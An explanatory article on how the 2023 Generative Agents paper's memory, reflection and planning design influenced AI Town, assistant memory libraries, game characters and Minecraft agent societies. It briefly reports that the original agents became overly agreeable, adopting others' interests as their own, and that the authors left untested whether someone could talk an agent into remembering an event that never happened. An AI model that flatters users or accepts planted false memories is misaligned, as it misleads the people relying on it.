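# The influence of Michael Bernstein and colleagues' generative agents on later agent systems

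## The 2023 generative agents paper: how the agents worked and what was tested

Generative agents are software characters whose behaviour comes from a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and continues or answers the text it receives. A program around the model records each character's experiences and gives the model the relevant ones whenever the character has to act or speak. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the idea with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 such characters. Programmers have since built open-source towns like AI Town, and game studios have tried out characters with memories. Social scientists argue over whether such agents can stand in for real people, a question that a later study of 1,000 real people examined.

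Joon Sung Park, the first author, was a third-year graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Michael Bernstein, an associate professor there, was the last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Their co-authors were Joseph O'Brien, a Stanford student; Carrie Cai and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google; and Percy Liang, also an associate professor at Stanford. They posted a draft in April 2023 and presented the final version that autumn at UIST, a conference on user interfaces.

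Most of the same team had already written *Social Simulacra* (2022), which used the LLM GPT-3 to fill planned Reddit communities with invented members and their posts, though those members had no memory. The 2023 paper also drew on older cognitive architectures such as Soar, which are general frameworks for an agent's memories and processes. These had been used for game characters and simulated pilots, but the agents could only take actions that people wrote by hand.

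According to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), Park thought the field had given up on lifelike agents about ten years earlier because the problem was too hard. LLMs made it worth attempting again, since a model trained on a great deal of text about people can produce plausible behaviour for one narrow situation, though it is much worse at keeping a character consistent over days. The architecture addresses that weakness, and Park regards its diagram as the team's main technical contribution.

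### Memory and retrieval

Each agent begins as a one-paragraph description of its name, job, family and opinions of the neighbours. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as an initial memory. At every time step after that, the game server sends information about whatever is within the agent's visual range, and the program adds these observations to the memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain language. Typical entries are "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty".

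The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT with a small context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), and an agent's list of experiences quickly outgrew it. Summarising everything also worked poorly. When the researchers asked Isabella, who runs the cafe, what she was passionate about, sheGave a vague answer about collaborations and cleanliness if she was working from a summary of all her experiences. With a few well-chosen memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning the Valentine's Day party.

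Retrieval is the step that chooses those memories. It gives each memory three scores:

- **Recency** is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the LLM assigns when the memory enters the stream. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
- **Relevance** is the similarity between the memory and the current situation. The program turns both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Texts with close meanings score near 1.

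The program then rescales each score across the agent's memories, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Finally it adds the three with equal weights:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The top memories that fit into the context window go into the prompt.

Suppose Isabella is talking to her friend Maria about the party and has only three memories. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the scaled one.

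| Memory | Hours since last access | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refrigerator is empty | 2 | 0.990 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maria offered to help decorate the cafe | 24 | 0.887 → 0.49 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.49 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 48 | 0.786 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 1.10 |

The day-old offer of help scores much higher, in large part because of the rescaling. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 every hour, so a memory takes almost six days to lose half of it, and over two days the raw value never falls below about 0.79. Rescaling stretches that small gap to the full range, so it counts as much as the difference between the least and most important memories.

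Park and colleagues left the tuning of these scores to future research, but it may matter a good deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook that still teaches the design, has students run one scenario twice, once with ordinary memory and once with negatively biased memory. It warns that even a subtle change in memory weighting can alter how an agent acts and plans.

### Reflection

Observations alone led to some poor judgments. "Generative Agents" gives the example of Klaus Mueller, a sociology student who was asked which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. The model picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour Klaus met most often, although the two only ever passed each other. The better answer was Maria, who shares his interest in research, but no single observation records that shared interest.

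The agents produce such conclusions through periodic reflection. The program keeps a running sum of the importance of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150, which takes about 50 events rated 3, or 19 rated 8. This happened two or three times per game day. The program shows the LLM the 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. It then uses each question to retrieve memories, and the LLM writes insights based on them, citing the numbered records behind each one. For example, it cited four records for the insight "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification".

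The agent stores its insights in the memory stream with pointers to their evidence, and they are ranked for retrieval like any other memory. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so an agent may form several layers of conclusions from its observations. The pointers help a developer trace where a conclusion came from, but the conclusion may not follow from the evidence.

### Planning and reacting

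When the program prompted the model only for what Klaus should do at that moment, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, though each choice made sense at the time. Planning his day in advance fixed this.

Each morning the LLM receives the agent's description and a summary of the previous day, and writes a plan of five to eight blocks, such as classes from 10:00 and composing music from 1:00 to 5:00. It then splits the blocks into hours and the hours into actions of 5–15 minutes, such as a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. To save computation, the program works out the details only for the near future. It also stores the plans in the memory stream, each with a place, a starting time and a duration.

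An agent's plan can change at any time step. When the agent observes something, the program retrieves the agent's memories of that person or thing and prompts the LLM to choose whether the agent continues its plan or reacts. Most observations don't change the plan. In the paper's example, John Lin comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The program looks up their relationship and Eddy's current activity, and the LLM suggests that John ask Eddy about his music. The program then rewrites John's plan from that minute on and generates a conversation, basing each line on the speaker's memories of the other and the dialogue so far.

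Each action also needs a location. The program stores the town as a tree (house, then garden, then a spot in the garden) and has the LLM choose a branch at each level. Ordinary game code then walks the character there. "Generative Agents" notes that words like "decide" are shorthand for all this and do not imply genuine agency.

### The interview test

The first of two evaluations measured believability, or how lifelike the behaviour seems to a human judge. After two game days, the researchers interviewed the agents with 25 questions on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. They collected answers from the full design and from three ablations, which are versions with parts removed. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, also watched a replay of an agent's life and answered as that agent. Then 100 judges, who could watch the replay and read the agent's memories,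 ranked the answers from most to least believable.

The authors converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory stream at all | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. The crowdworkers were a low standard for comparison, and the authors say the crowdworkers' performance was not meant to represent the best that people could do.

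The full architecture performed best, with a clear lead over an LLM without memory. It is harder to say how much each part contributed, because the researchers disabled parts only during the interviews. Every agent had already run for two simulated days with the full architecture, and the ablations only hid some of its memories while it answered. The researchers chose this method because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. They call the resulting differences a "conservative estimate", arguing that a town without reflection or planning would have taken a different course. That is plausible, but they never reran the simulation to check.

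Planning has the weakest support. No version lacked planning alone, so the only evidence is that the score fell from 26.88 to 25.64 when agents without reflections also lost their plans. That drop of 1.24 points is the smallest of the three. Hiding reflections lowered the score by 3.01, and hiding observations after reflections and plans were gone lowered it by 4.43. An interview also seems a poor way to test planning, because the three lunches that motivated it are a fault in how an agent spends its day, and nobody would notice them in its answers. The questions follow the parts of the architecture, with one category for plans and another for reflections, which probably favours the full design somewhat.

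The paper also reports a standardised effect size of 8.16 between the full design and the version without memory. An effect size normally compares a difference in averages with the spread of individual results, and 8 would be enormous. Here the denominator is TrueSkill's sigma, which Microsoft defines as the uncertainty about a player's skill, not how much the player's performance varies from game to game. Sigma tends to shrink as results accumulate, so recruiting more judges could have raised the effect size without any change in the agents. The figure is also hard to reproduce, since dividing the gap of 8.68 points by sigmas of about 0.7 gives roughly 12.

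Later accounts have sometimes overstated the evidence. The town ran for two days, and agents without reflection only answered questions. But Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, incorrectly writes that the town produced months of coherent social behaviour and that removing reflection made the agents repetitive within 48 simulated hours.

### Two days in Smallville

In the second evaluation, the researchers let all 25 agents interact for two game days and tracked how two pieces of news spread. Isabella planned to hold a Valentine's Day party at her cafe, and another agent, Sam, planned to run for mayor. At first, no other agents knew about these plans. By the end, 13 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers checked each agent's claim to know the news by finding the conversation in its memory stream where it had learned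 it.

Five of the 12 invited agents came to the party. The authors interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three had a conflict, like the painter Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had never included the party in their plans for the day, which looks like a failure of the link between memory and planning.

The agents also got to know one another. The researchers counted two agents as connected if each knew of the other. Network density, the share of possible pairs that were connected, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. The agents made up six of their 453 answers about other agents.

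The party became the best-known part of the paper, and it is a good demonstration because nobody scripted the invitations or the decorating. The researchers didplant slightly more than Isabella's intention to hold it, since Maria's description included a crush on Klaus, whom she then invited as her date. The larger problem is that the paper has no second town to compare with this one, so readers can't tell whether a simpler design would have spread the news just as well or how much the numbers would vary by chance.

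Park and colleagues report several kinds of error. Some agents failed to retrieve what they knew. Tom, for example, was sure that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but unsure whether there was a party. Others embellished what they knew, as when Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. As agents learned of more places, they chose less suitable ones, and several began having lunch in the bar. Agents also entered shops after closing time, and walked into an occupied one-person bathroom in the dorm because they assumed it was for several people, as dorm bathrooms usually are. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to follow instructions made the agents too polite and too agreeable. Mei greeted her husband formally, and Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading, and over time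 took on other people's interests as her own.

They also list things they had not tested, such as whether someone could talk an agent into remembering an event that never happened. Simulating two game days in the town cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several days, which made longer or larger simulations hard to attempt in 2023.

### The authors' prediction and how to trace descent

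GPT-4 was still available only by invitation when Bernstein and colleagues did this work. They expected better models to improve the agents' behaviour, but thought the basic architecture of memory, planning and reflection would likely stay the same. They selected memories for the model because the whole stream did not fit into the context window and could distract the model even if it did. Longer context windows weaken only the first reason. Du notes that models still recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from either end.

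To check the prediction, we need to know which later systems were based on this one, and the evidence for that varies widely in strength. Reused code is the strongest evidence. Bernstein and colleagues published their code, so anyone can compare it with a later system's code.

Mesa-LLM is a clear case of a system that acknowledges its debt to the paper and uses the same mechanism. It is an add-on that brings LLMs to agent-based models, simulations in which a group's behaviour arises from many individual agents following rules. In *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, its developers credit both the paper and its retrieval code, and add that theirs is "not a strict copy". They kept the 0.995 decay and the rescaling to 0–1, but they rate importance from 1 to 5 and count simulation steps instead of game hours. They have not yet added relevance, one of the three parts of the original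 formula.

A citation alone is much weaker evidence of influence. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) reports an earlier finding by Valenzuela and Etzioni that only about 15% of citations use or extend the cited work. Most of the rest mention related research or make a comparison.

Resemblance to the generative agents is the weakest evidence of influence, because the ideas in the paper have several other sources. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes agents that use a cue to fetch long-term facts and experiences into working memory, a method much older than LLMs. Programs that retrieve documents for a language model date from 2020. Reflexion, another 2023 system, had agents write and store critiques of their own failed attempts. A developer who gives an agent a searchable memory and a step for learning from experience could have taken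 the idea from any of these.

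## AI Town and other open-source versions since 2023

Programmers began rebuilding the generative agents before they could see the original code, working only from the paper, which printed several of the prompts. Park and colleagues' code was on GitHub by 10 August 2023, four months after their draft.

One early version came from LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for programs that use LLMs. As in the paper, its retriever combines a memory's similarity to the current situation with how recently the agent used it, and takes importance as an extra score. The agent also reflects, as in the paper, once the importance of its new memories passes a threshold, but LangChain's Python class has no threshold until the developer sets one. The agent's list of current plans starts out empty.

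The example in LangChain's JavaScript documentation has no daily planning either. Its main character, Tommie, has just moved to a new town and needs a job. The developer types in Tommie's whole day as 28 observations, and the LLM only writes a reaction to each. Some of the observations are decisions, such as applying for a job that Tommie heard strangers discussing. In Smallville, the agent's own program would have had to generate these decisions.

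The example also shows the embellishment that Park and colleagues had reported. Tommie's memories mention a childhood dog called Bruno, and when asked about the dog, Tommie described him as a black Labrador Retriever. Eve, his career counsellor, said Tommie was a recent college graduate, though all she had heard about him was that he was hard to work with.

Other programmers moved the agents to new settings. The GitHub user mkturkcan put them in Phandalin, a town from a Dungeons & Dragons adventure. Another GitHub project, also named Smallville, runs them on a server for video games written in Java or JavaScript.

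The Stanford code has attracted a lot of interest. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 21,091 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Stars measure attention rather than use, so Mesa-LLM's borrowing from the retrieval code is better evidence of reuse.

### How AI Town began

AI Town started as a hobby project of Yoko Li, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. She described its origin in The Cognitive Revolution's *Why a16z Built a Town for AI People*, a podcast interview with her colleague Martin Casado and James Cowling, the chief technology officer of the software company Convex.

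Li had earlier built Companion App, in which people chat with AI characters that remember them. Its users asked what would happen if the characters were part of a group. Over a weekend, she and her husband built a small town based on the paper. The town ran in a single user's browser, so several people could not share it. Convex, in which a16z had invested, therefore wrote a game engine that keeps one shared world on a server. The prototype took two days and the whole build took two weeks. They released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change the code and sell the result.

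Li says no generative-agent code was open source when her team started, and that this was one of their reasons for publishing theirs. The dates fit her account. Star History's *a16z-infra/ai-town* traces the project back to July 2023, and it topped GitHub's list of trending TypeScript projects on 17 August, a week after the Stanford code became public. Li's team later studied the Stanford code too, and the project's GitHub page names the paper as its inspiration.

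### What AI Town kept and what it dropped

When AI Town launched, The Decoder's *"AI Town" lets you build your own GPT-based AI civilization* reported that a16z had recreated Smallville. AI Town's code is much simpler than that suggests. A werewolf game built on AI Town includes a copy of its memory code, available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs. QueryStar's *Comparing the Parallel AI Universes* gives the same numbers for AI Town itself as those in the copy.

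| Part | Smallville | AI Town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What enters memory | Observations, reflections and plans | Conversation summaries and reflections |
| Importance | 1 to 10 | 0 to 9 |
| Recency | 0.995 per game hour | 0.99 per real hour |
| Memories scored | All | Usually the 30 most relevant |
| Reflection starts when | Importance passes 150 | Importance passes 500 within the latest 100 memories |
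| Planning | A new daily schedule, revised as things happen | One fixed goal |

AI Town's memory scoring is the part most clearly taken from Smallville. It rescales recency, importance and relevance and adds them together, exactly as Smallville does. Its importance prompt also uses the same examples, brushing teeth and a break-up, so coincidence is very unlikely.

One important difference is that, to find three memories, the program first fetches the 30 closest in meaning to the current conversation and scores only those. It therefore never considers an important memory about something else. The programmers knew this and left a note in the code to fetch some recent and important memories as well.

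Recency can also have no effect on the ranking. The code rounds the time since each memory's last use down to whole hours, so in a town less than an hour old every memory has the same recency. Rescaling then divides zero by zero, which makes every memory's total score an invalid number. The sort most likely leaves the memories in the order the database returned them, which is by relevance alone.

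The agents' memory has changed more. After each conversation, the LLM summarizes it from the agent's point of view in at most 50 tokens (roughly 40 words), and is also instructed to say whether the agent liked the interaction. The program stores nothing about objects or places, so an AI Town agent can't notice that the refrigerator is empty. QueryStar compares the town to a chat room, where agents can walk, talk, reflect or stand idle.

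AI Town keeps a simplified form of reflection. It skips the step of posing questions and asks the LLM for three insights from the latest 100 memories. Like Smallville, it stores each insight with pointers to the memories that support it.

The threshold probably makes these reflections much rarer than in Smallville. The program takes the latest 100 memories and adds up the ratings of those newer than the last reflection. Ratings run from 0 to 9, so an agent needs at least 56 conversations to pass the threshold of 500, or 84 if the average rating is 6. If the average is 5 or lower, as it could easily be for small talk between neighbours, the agent never reflects, because even 100 memories add up to no more than 500.

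AI Town drops the daily planning of the original generative agents. Each character has a "plan", but Vakil, in *Building AI Town's Backend*, shows that it is a line written by the developer, such as "You want to find love." The conversation code puts this line into the prompt as the agent's goals. According to AI Town's *Architecture*, a mixture of simple rules and calls to the LLM controls the agents. An agent could invite its neighbours to a Valentine's Day party, but none of them would have a schedule to add it to.

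LangChain's example and AI Town both keep the memory scores but omit daily planning, the part with the weakest support in the 2023 tests. This is probably not a judgment on planning. AI Town's makers wanted a town where people could watch characters talk, and a schedule adds a lot of work and model calls for little benefit there.

### AI Town since its launch

AI Town had over 5,000 stars within weeks. Macartney's *AI Town v2* presented a new version in which users could walk around the town and talk to its residents. Convex staff spread rumours among the agents and saw the rumours come up in later conversations with other people. That resembles the spread of news in Smallville, but Macartney gives no counts, so this is an anecdote, not a replication. He also mentions several clones, including Cat Town, AI Silicon Valley and his favourite, Zaranova.

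An early copy of AI Town's instructions on GitHub lists OpenAI for generating text and Pinecone, a commercial database, for searching memories. By September 2025 the default model was llama3, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer, and Convex handled the search. A local model avoids the usage fees that had made Smallville expensive to run, but it can be slow. If it is, the developers suggest putting only one memory into each prompt. According to a page on Ecosyste.ms, another team's fork (a modified copy) installs with one click, for people who want to run a town without changing it.

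AI Town still seems to attract some interest and occasional maintenance. On 4 November 2026, Star History counted about 10,800 stars in total and no code changes in the previous week. SourcePulse's undated *ai-town* page gives almost the same number of stars, so it probably comes from around that time. It lists a commit from four days earlier and eight proposed changes in the previous 30 days. The number of people who run a town is unknown.

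### The memory of working assistants

The paper can't have sparked AutoGPT, BabyAGI or CAMEL, three early systems in which LLMs pursued tasks with little supervision, because all three were public by 3 April 2023 and Park and colleagues posted their draft on 7 April. DAIR.AI Academy says in its summary of the paper that it did, and some accounts credit the paper with a much wider influence on agents that do useful work.

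Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko tested memory systems and surveyed their history in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). They name three foundational systems, all from 2023: "Generative Agents", Reflexion and MemGPT.

Reflexion came out in March 2023, a few weeks before "Generative Agents", so its idea of reflection can't have come from Smallville. An agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. The LLM then writes a critique of what went wrong, which the program adds to the prompt for the next attempt. Smallville's agents have no set task and reflect on whatever has happened to them. Reflexion keeps only one to three critiques because larger collections gave the agent contradictory advice. With so few, it has little need for a retrieval formula.

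MemGPT followed in October 2023. Its memory system is modeled on computer operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. The context window serves as the fast memory and holds the instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, the most recent messages and a running summary of older ones. Everything else is kept in outside storage. When the window is nearly full, the program warns the model, which can call functions to save information or search for it. The model thus does much of the work that Smallville's program did by fixed rules.

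Sheverev and colleagues think MemGPT's lasting contribution is the principle that an agent manages its own memory. They see the same principle in the memory files of coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads at the start of a session. The comparison is somewhat loose, since developers often write these files themselves. The files resemble Smallville's memory system even less, because the agent reads them without scoring their entries.

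Two small companies that describe where their designs came from also credit work other than generative agents. Emotion Machine, which makes AI companions, says the MemGPT paper was probably its most useful early framing. Fabric's *How AI Agents Learn and Remember* presents its assistant's memory as inspired by CoALA, a framework that applies psychologists' distinctions between kinds of memory to LLM agents. Two companies are too few to say much about the industry, but they show that developers had other sources for such designs.

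The evidence that "Generative Agents" influenced later systems comes mainly from how they retrieve memories. Sheverev and colleagues write that most retrieval-based memories still use the paper's scoring method, but they give no count, and their own descriptions only partly support the claim. The best example is Mem0, a popular memory library for assistants, which ranks facts by relevance, importance and recency. Graphiti instead combines searches by meaning and by keyword with links between facts, and HippoRAG uses a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages.

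*Mem0* (2025) gives the example of a user who says she is vegetarian and avoids dairy, but whose assistant later suggests chicken. To prevent such mistakes, Mem0 extracts individual facts from conversations and updates them when new information conflicts with the old. Smallville's memory stream, by contrast, only grows. If a user moved from Berlin to Lisbon, it would keep both addresses and could still rank the old one higher for importance or relevance. Outdated memories may even make a simulated character lifelike, but they are usually errors in an assistant.

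The word "reflect" is similarly weak evidence that a system descends from generative agents. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system with three operations called retain, recall and reflect. The reflect operation uses stored memories to answer questions and update beliefs. This overlaps with what Smallville's agents do, but the name could have come from Reflexion or from ordinary English.

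It is also unclear how much the more elaborate designs help. Sheverev and colleagues had several systems answer questions about research papers, allowing each about 30,000 characters of retrieved text per question. Plain retrieval of passages scored 7.25 out of 10, Mem0 6.97 and Hindsight 6.53. The researchers estimate that their LLM judge can only distinguish scores about a point or more apart, so these three are effectively tied. On this test, neither Mem0's ranking nor Hindsight's reflection gave a clear advantage over plain retrieval, which uses neither. The result might not carry over to a long-running assistant, because papers differ from an agent's own experiences.

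## Game studios and agents in game worlds since 2023

Most non-player characters (NPCs), the characters no human controls, follow handwritten rules. One common method is the finite-state machine, which keeps a character in one of a few states and has rules for switching between them. A guard might patrol until he sees the player, chase them, and resume patrolling when he loses sight of them. A behaviour tree arranges such rules in branches. The game checks them in order many times a second and runs the first branch whose conditions hold, so "flee if badly hurt" can take priority over "attack if an enemy is near".

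Both methods are fast and predictable, and Park and colleagues noted that they can handle simple social behaviour, as in The Sims. But a character can only do what someone has written for it. To stage a Valentine's Day party, a developer would normally have to script dozens of characters, while in Smallville the researchers only had to give one agent the idea. This was a large part of their case for using generative agents in games. They acknowledged that many people considered the existing methods good enough for existing games.

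### Ubisoft's NEO NPC

Ubisoft presented its NEO NPCs at the Game Developers Conference in March 2024. According to Ubisoft, a small research team in Paris built the prototype with a language model from Inworld, a company that supplies AI characters to game developers. Narrative director Virginie Mosser wrote each character's backstory, personality and way of speaking. Data scientist Mélanie Lopez Malet then used instructions and filters to keep the model in character. The characters also had a narrative arc, and Mosser stressed that they "do not have free will".

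NVIDIA's *Ubisoft’s NEO NPCs Explores the Possibilities of Digital Humans in Games* lists conversation memory, awareness of surroundings and strategic decision-making among the abilities in Ubisoft's demo. One character, Iron, helped the player plan a break-in, but Ubisoft does not describe her planning her own day or reflecting on her experiences, and does not mention the Stanford work. Remembering a conversation is only a weak resemblance to generative agents, since ordinary chatbots do it too.

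Ubisoft's demo worked unevenly. In GamesIndustry.biz's *If there is no value in gen AI for creatives*, the interviewer suggested moving the planning session to the pub. The character Iron called it a good idea but said they needed to focus, which is how Ubisoft wanted her to behave. 80 Level relays another test, in which the character Bloom could not describe his surroundings and gave generic replies.

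### inZOI and PUBG Ally

The following January, NVIDIA (2025) published a design for "autonomous game characters" with perception, planning, reflection and memory. These parts resemble Smallville's but work differently. Characters retrieve memories by similarity alone, while Smallville's agents also score them for recency and importance. Characters reflect by asking whether an earlier action was the right choice, which is closer to Reflexion than to the conclusions Smallville's agents draw about people. NVIDIA credits neither Smallville nor Reflexion.

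Krafton's life simulation inZOI was one of the first games to use the technology. It entered early access on 28 March 2025 with an optional, experimental feature called Smart Zoi. The player can type a life goal for a character, and a small language model chooses from the game's existing actions. The player can also read the character's thoughts. NVIDIA says Smart Zois adjust their schedules at the end of each day based on their experiences.

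Of the commercial games discussed here, inZOI is the most similar to Smallville. It has the daily planning that AI Town dropped, and its director told PC Gamer (*Inzoi is creating a newfangled life sim NPC*) that inner thoughts give characters "additional layers of insight about themselves and other Zois", which sounds much like reflection. But neither he nor NVIDIA mentions the Stanford work, and the similarities may simply come from The Sims, which inspired Park and colleagues' Smallville and is the same kind of game as inZOI.

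Krafton's second character, PUBG Ally, is a teammate in the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds that players talk to by voice. It was in public beta from 17 to 30 June 2026. Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son of Krafton told NVIDIA that Ally keeps a profile of the player and a record of their earlier matches. One player asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match on it found the gun without being asked. Krafton trained the model to look up facts about the current match, such as health and ammunition, in the game itself rather than rely on its memory. A behaviour tree still handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat.

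| | NEO NPC | Smart Zoi | PUBG Ally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Prototype, 2024 | Optional feature, 2025 | Two-week beta, 2026 |
| Memory | The conversation | Experiences that inform the schedule | Player profile and past matches |
| Reflection | None described | Inner thoughts | None described |
| Planning | A mission, with the player | A daily schedule | No daily planning described |
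| What people script | Backstory, story arc and limits | The available actions | Fast movement and combat |
| Model | Inworld's, online | 0.5 billion parameters, on the player's PC | 2 billion parameters, on the player's PC |
| Credit to Stanford | None | None | None |

Grand Theft Auto VI, one of the biggest releases of 2026, almost certainly doesn't use language models for its NPCs, since the chief executive of its publisher, Take-Two, said generative AI played no part in the game's development. 稲川 (2026), in *『GTA6』開発に生成AIは「一切関与していない」*, reports that the remark drew new attention in late November and restarted an argument among players about AI. The game's passers-by instead depend on a very large amount of handmade material, including 600,000 animations (Creative Bloq, *Rockstar art-directed 600,000 animations for GTA 6’s background characters*). NPR's *How non-player characters in 'Grand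 Theft Auto VI'* (2026) credits "barks", short lines of dialogue for characters around the game world, with making the game more immersive.

### Project Sid and its predecessor

The best-documented descendants of Smallville in a game world came from researchers, several of whom later worked at the start-up Altera. Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) described their first system in *Lyfe Agents*, where they present Park and colleagues' design as a notable example and call their own characters "a type of generative agents". They objected that Smallville was slow and expensive because it called an LLM for nearly everything.

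In Lyfe Agents, the LLM picks an activity such as talking, and the agent continues with it until a simple check, such as a timer or a test for repetitive conversation, ends it. The memory system groups similar memories, has the LLM summarise each group, and deletes old entries that closely resemble new ones, whereas Smallville's memory stream keeps growing. Kaiya and colleagues put the cost at $0.50 per agent per hour, which they estimate is 30 to 100 times less than Smallville's.

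They tested the agents in a murder mystery. In the hardest version, with nine agents, the police officer identified the killer more than 60% of the time after 15 minutes. He did worse when the researchers replaced the memory system with a plain list. This ablation lasted the whole run, whereas Park and colleagues hid memories only during interviews, so it is better evidence that memory design changes what agents do.

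Altera then moved to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and survive the night. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) argue that most LLM agents run their steps one at a time, so a slow step like planning or reflection can delay the response to a threat. Smallville's agents work this way. Altera's architecture, PIANO, has ten modules, including memory, goal generation, social awareness and speech, that run in parallel at different speeds. Each module reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state.

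Parallel modules can contradict each other. For example, if Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, her speech module may answer "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. PIANO therefore has a central controller that receives selected information, makes the main decisions and sends them to the other modules. Ahn and colleagues cite the 2023 paper and thank Joon Sung Park for feedback. They kept the broad idea of agents with memories and goals, but their architecture is substantially new.

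The first social experiment tested whether agents would divide the work. The researchers put 30 agents with identical personalities in a village for 20 minutes and gave them the shared goal of surviving and building an efficient community. Agents became farmers, miners, guards and engineers, and mostly kept to these roles. Without the module for tracking what others were doing, the roles were more alike and did not last. In a village with a military goal, scouts and strategists appeared.

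Some of this stability came from the prompt, which told agents to keep their current subgoal unless they had achieved it. An LLM assigned the job titles afterwards from the agents' stated goals. Still, the agents' actions matched the titles fairly well, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences.

In the second experiment, 25 agents lived under a law that required them to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest at regular intervals. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes, and halfway through, the residents voted on changes to the law. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to 5–10% and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. When the researchers blocked any change to the law, payments stayed the same. This is good evidence that the agents followed the written rule. The experiment is weaker evidence that they can work out policy themselves, because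 the sample description of an anti-tax campaigner already specified that the rate should be "around 5-10%".

The third experiment followed the spread of ideas among 500 agents in six towns and the surrounding countryside. Different topics caught on in different towns, such as environmental projects in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. The researchers also planted 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. However, they counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, which would have included an agent that used either term while rejecting the religion. Park and colleagues used a stricter check, looking for the conversation in which each agent had learned the news.

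The evidence that ideas spread among the agents also comes from a single run. Altera tried running more than 1,000 agents, but its server could not keep up and some agents at times stopped responding. Ahn and colleagues add that their agents could not see, had poor spatial reasoning and lacked strong drives such as survival or curiosity. They also point out that a model trained on human writing can't show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing. There is a wider dispute about whether simulated societies can tell us about real ones.

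### Minecraft in October 2026

Two years later, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing agents, put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours. The agents' only goal was to "build a thriving civilization." They could send each other private messages and share files on a common computer.

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) reports that a group of agents began by cutting down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds, and that Ada, the first name in the directory, became their leader. Of the 34 deaths in the whole run, 22 happened around the first night. Agents that died lost only the items they were carrying, but the group became much more cautious and spent most of the remaining time in crowded shelters, rationing food through a ledger and issuing permits. The agents sent about 5,900 messages in all. Four of them spent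 11 minutes deciding who should fertilise one wheat field, according to 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026).

The headline of Tyson (2026), *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, gives "paralyzing bureaucracy" as the cause of the failure. Bureaucracy may have contributed, but Y Combinator's account suggests that hunger and the early deaths came first and the rationing was a response. With one run and no comparison group, it's hard to separate the effects of bureaucracy and hunger.

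Y Combinator says its project was inspired by Mindcraft and built on Mineflayer, two open-source Minecraft projects, and does not credit generative agents in its account of the design. The agents kept plans, food queues and a log of deaths in shared files, which is closer to a coding assistant's memory than to a memory stream. *Agents in Games* also cites a Google DeepMind project from the same month that had a much better outcome. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a shared memory and the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents defeated it in just over 27 hours, after 605 deaths.

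### What held studios back

Cost is an obstacle, as it was for the original town. Even at Lyfe Agents' $0.50 per hour, 25 characters would cost $500 over 40 hours of play, far more than the price of a game. More capable agents can cost more. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives an estimated cost of $520 for the dragon run, or nearly $5 per agent per hour.

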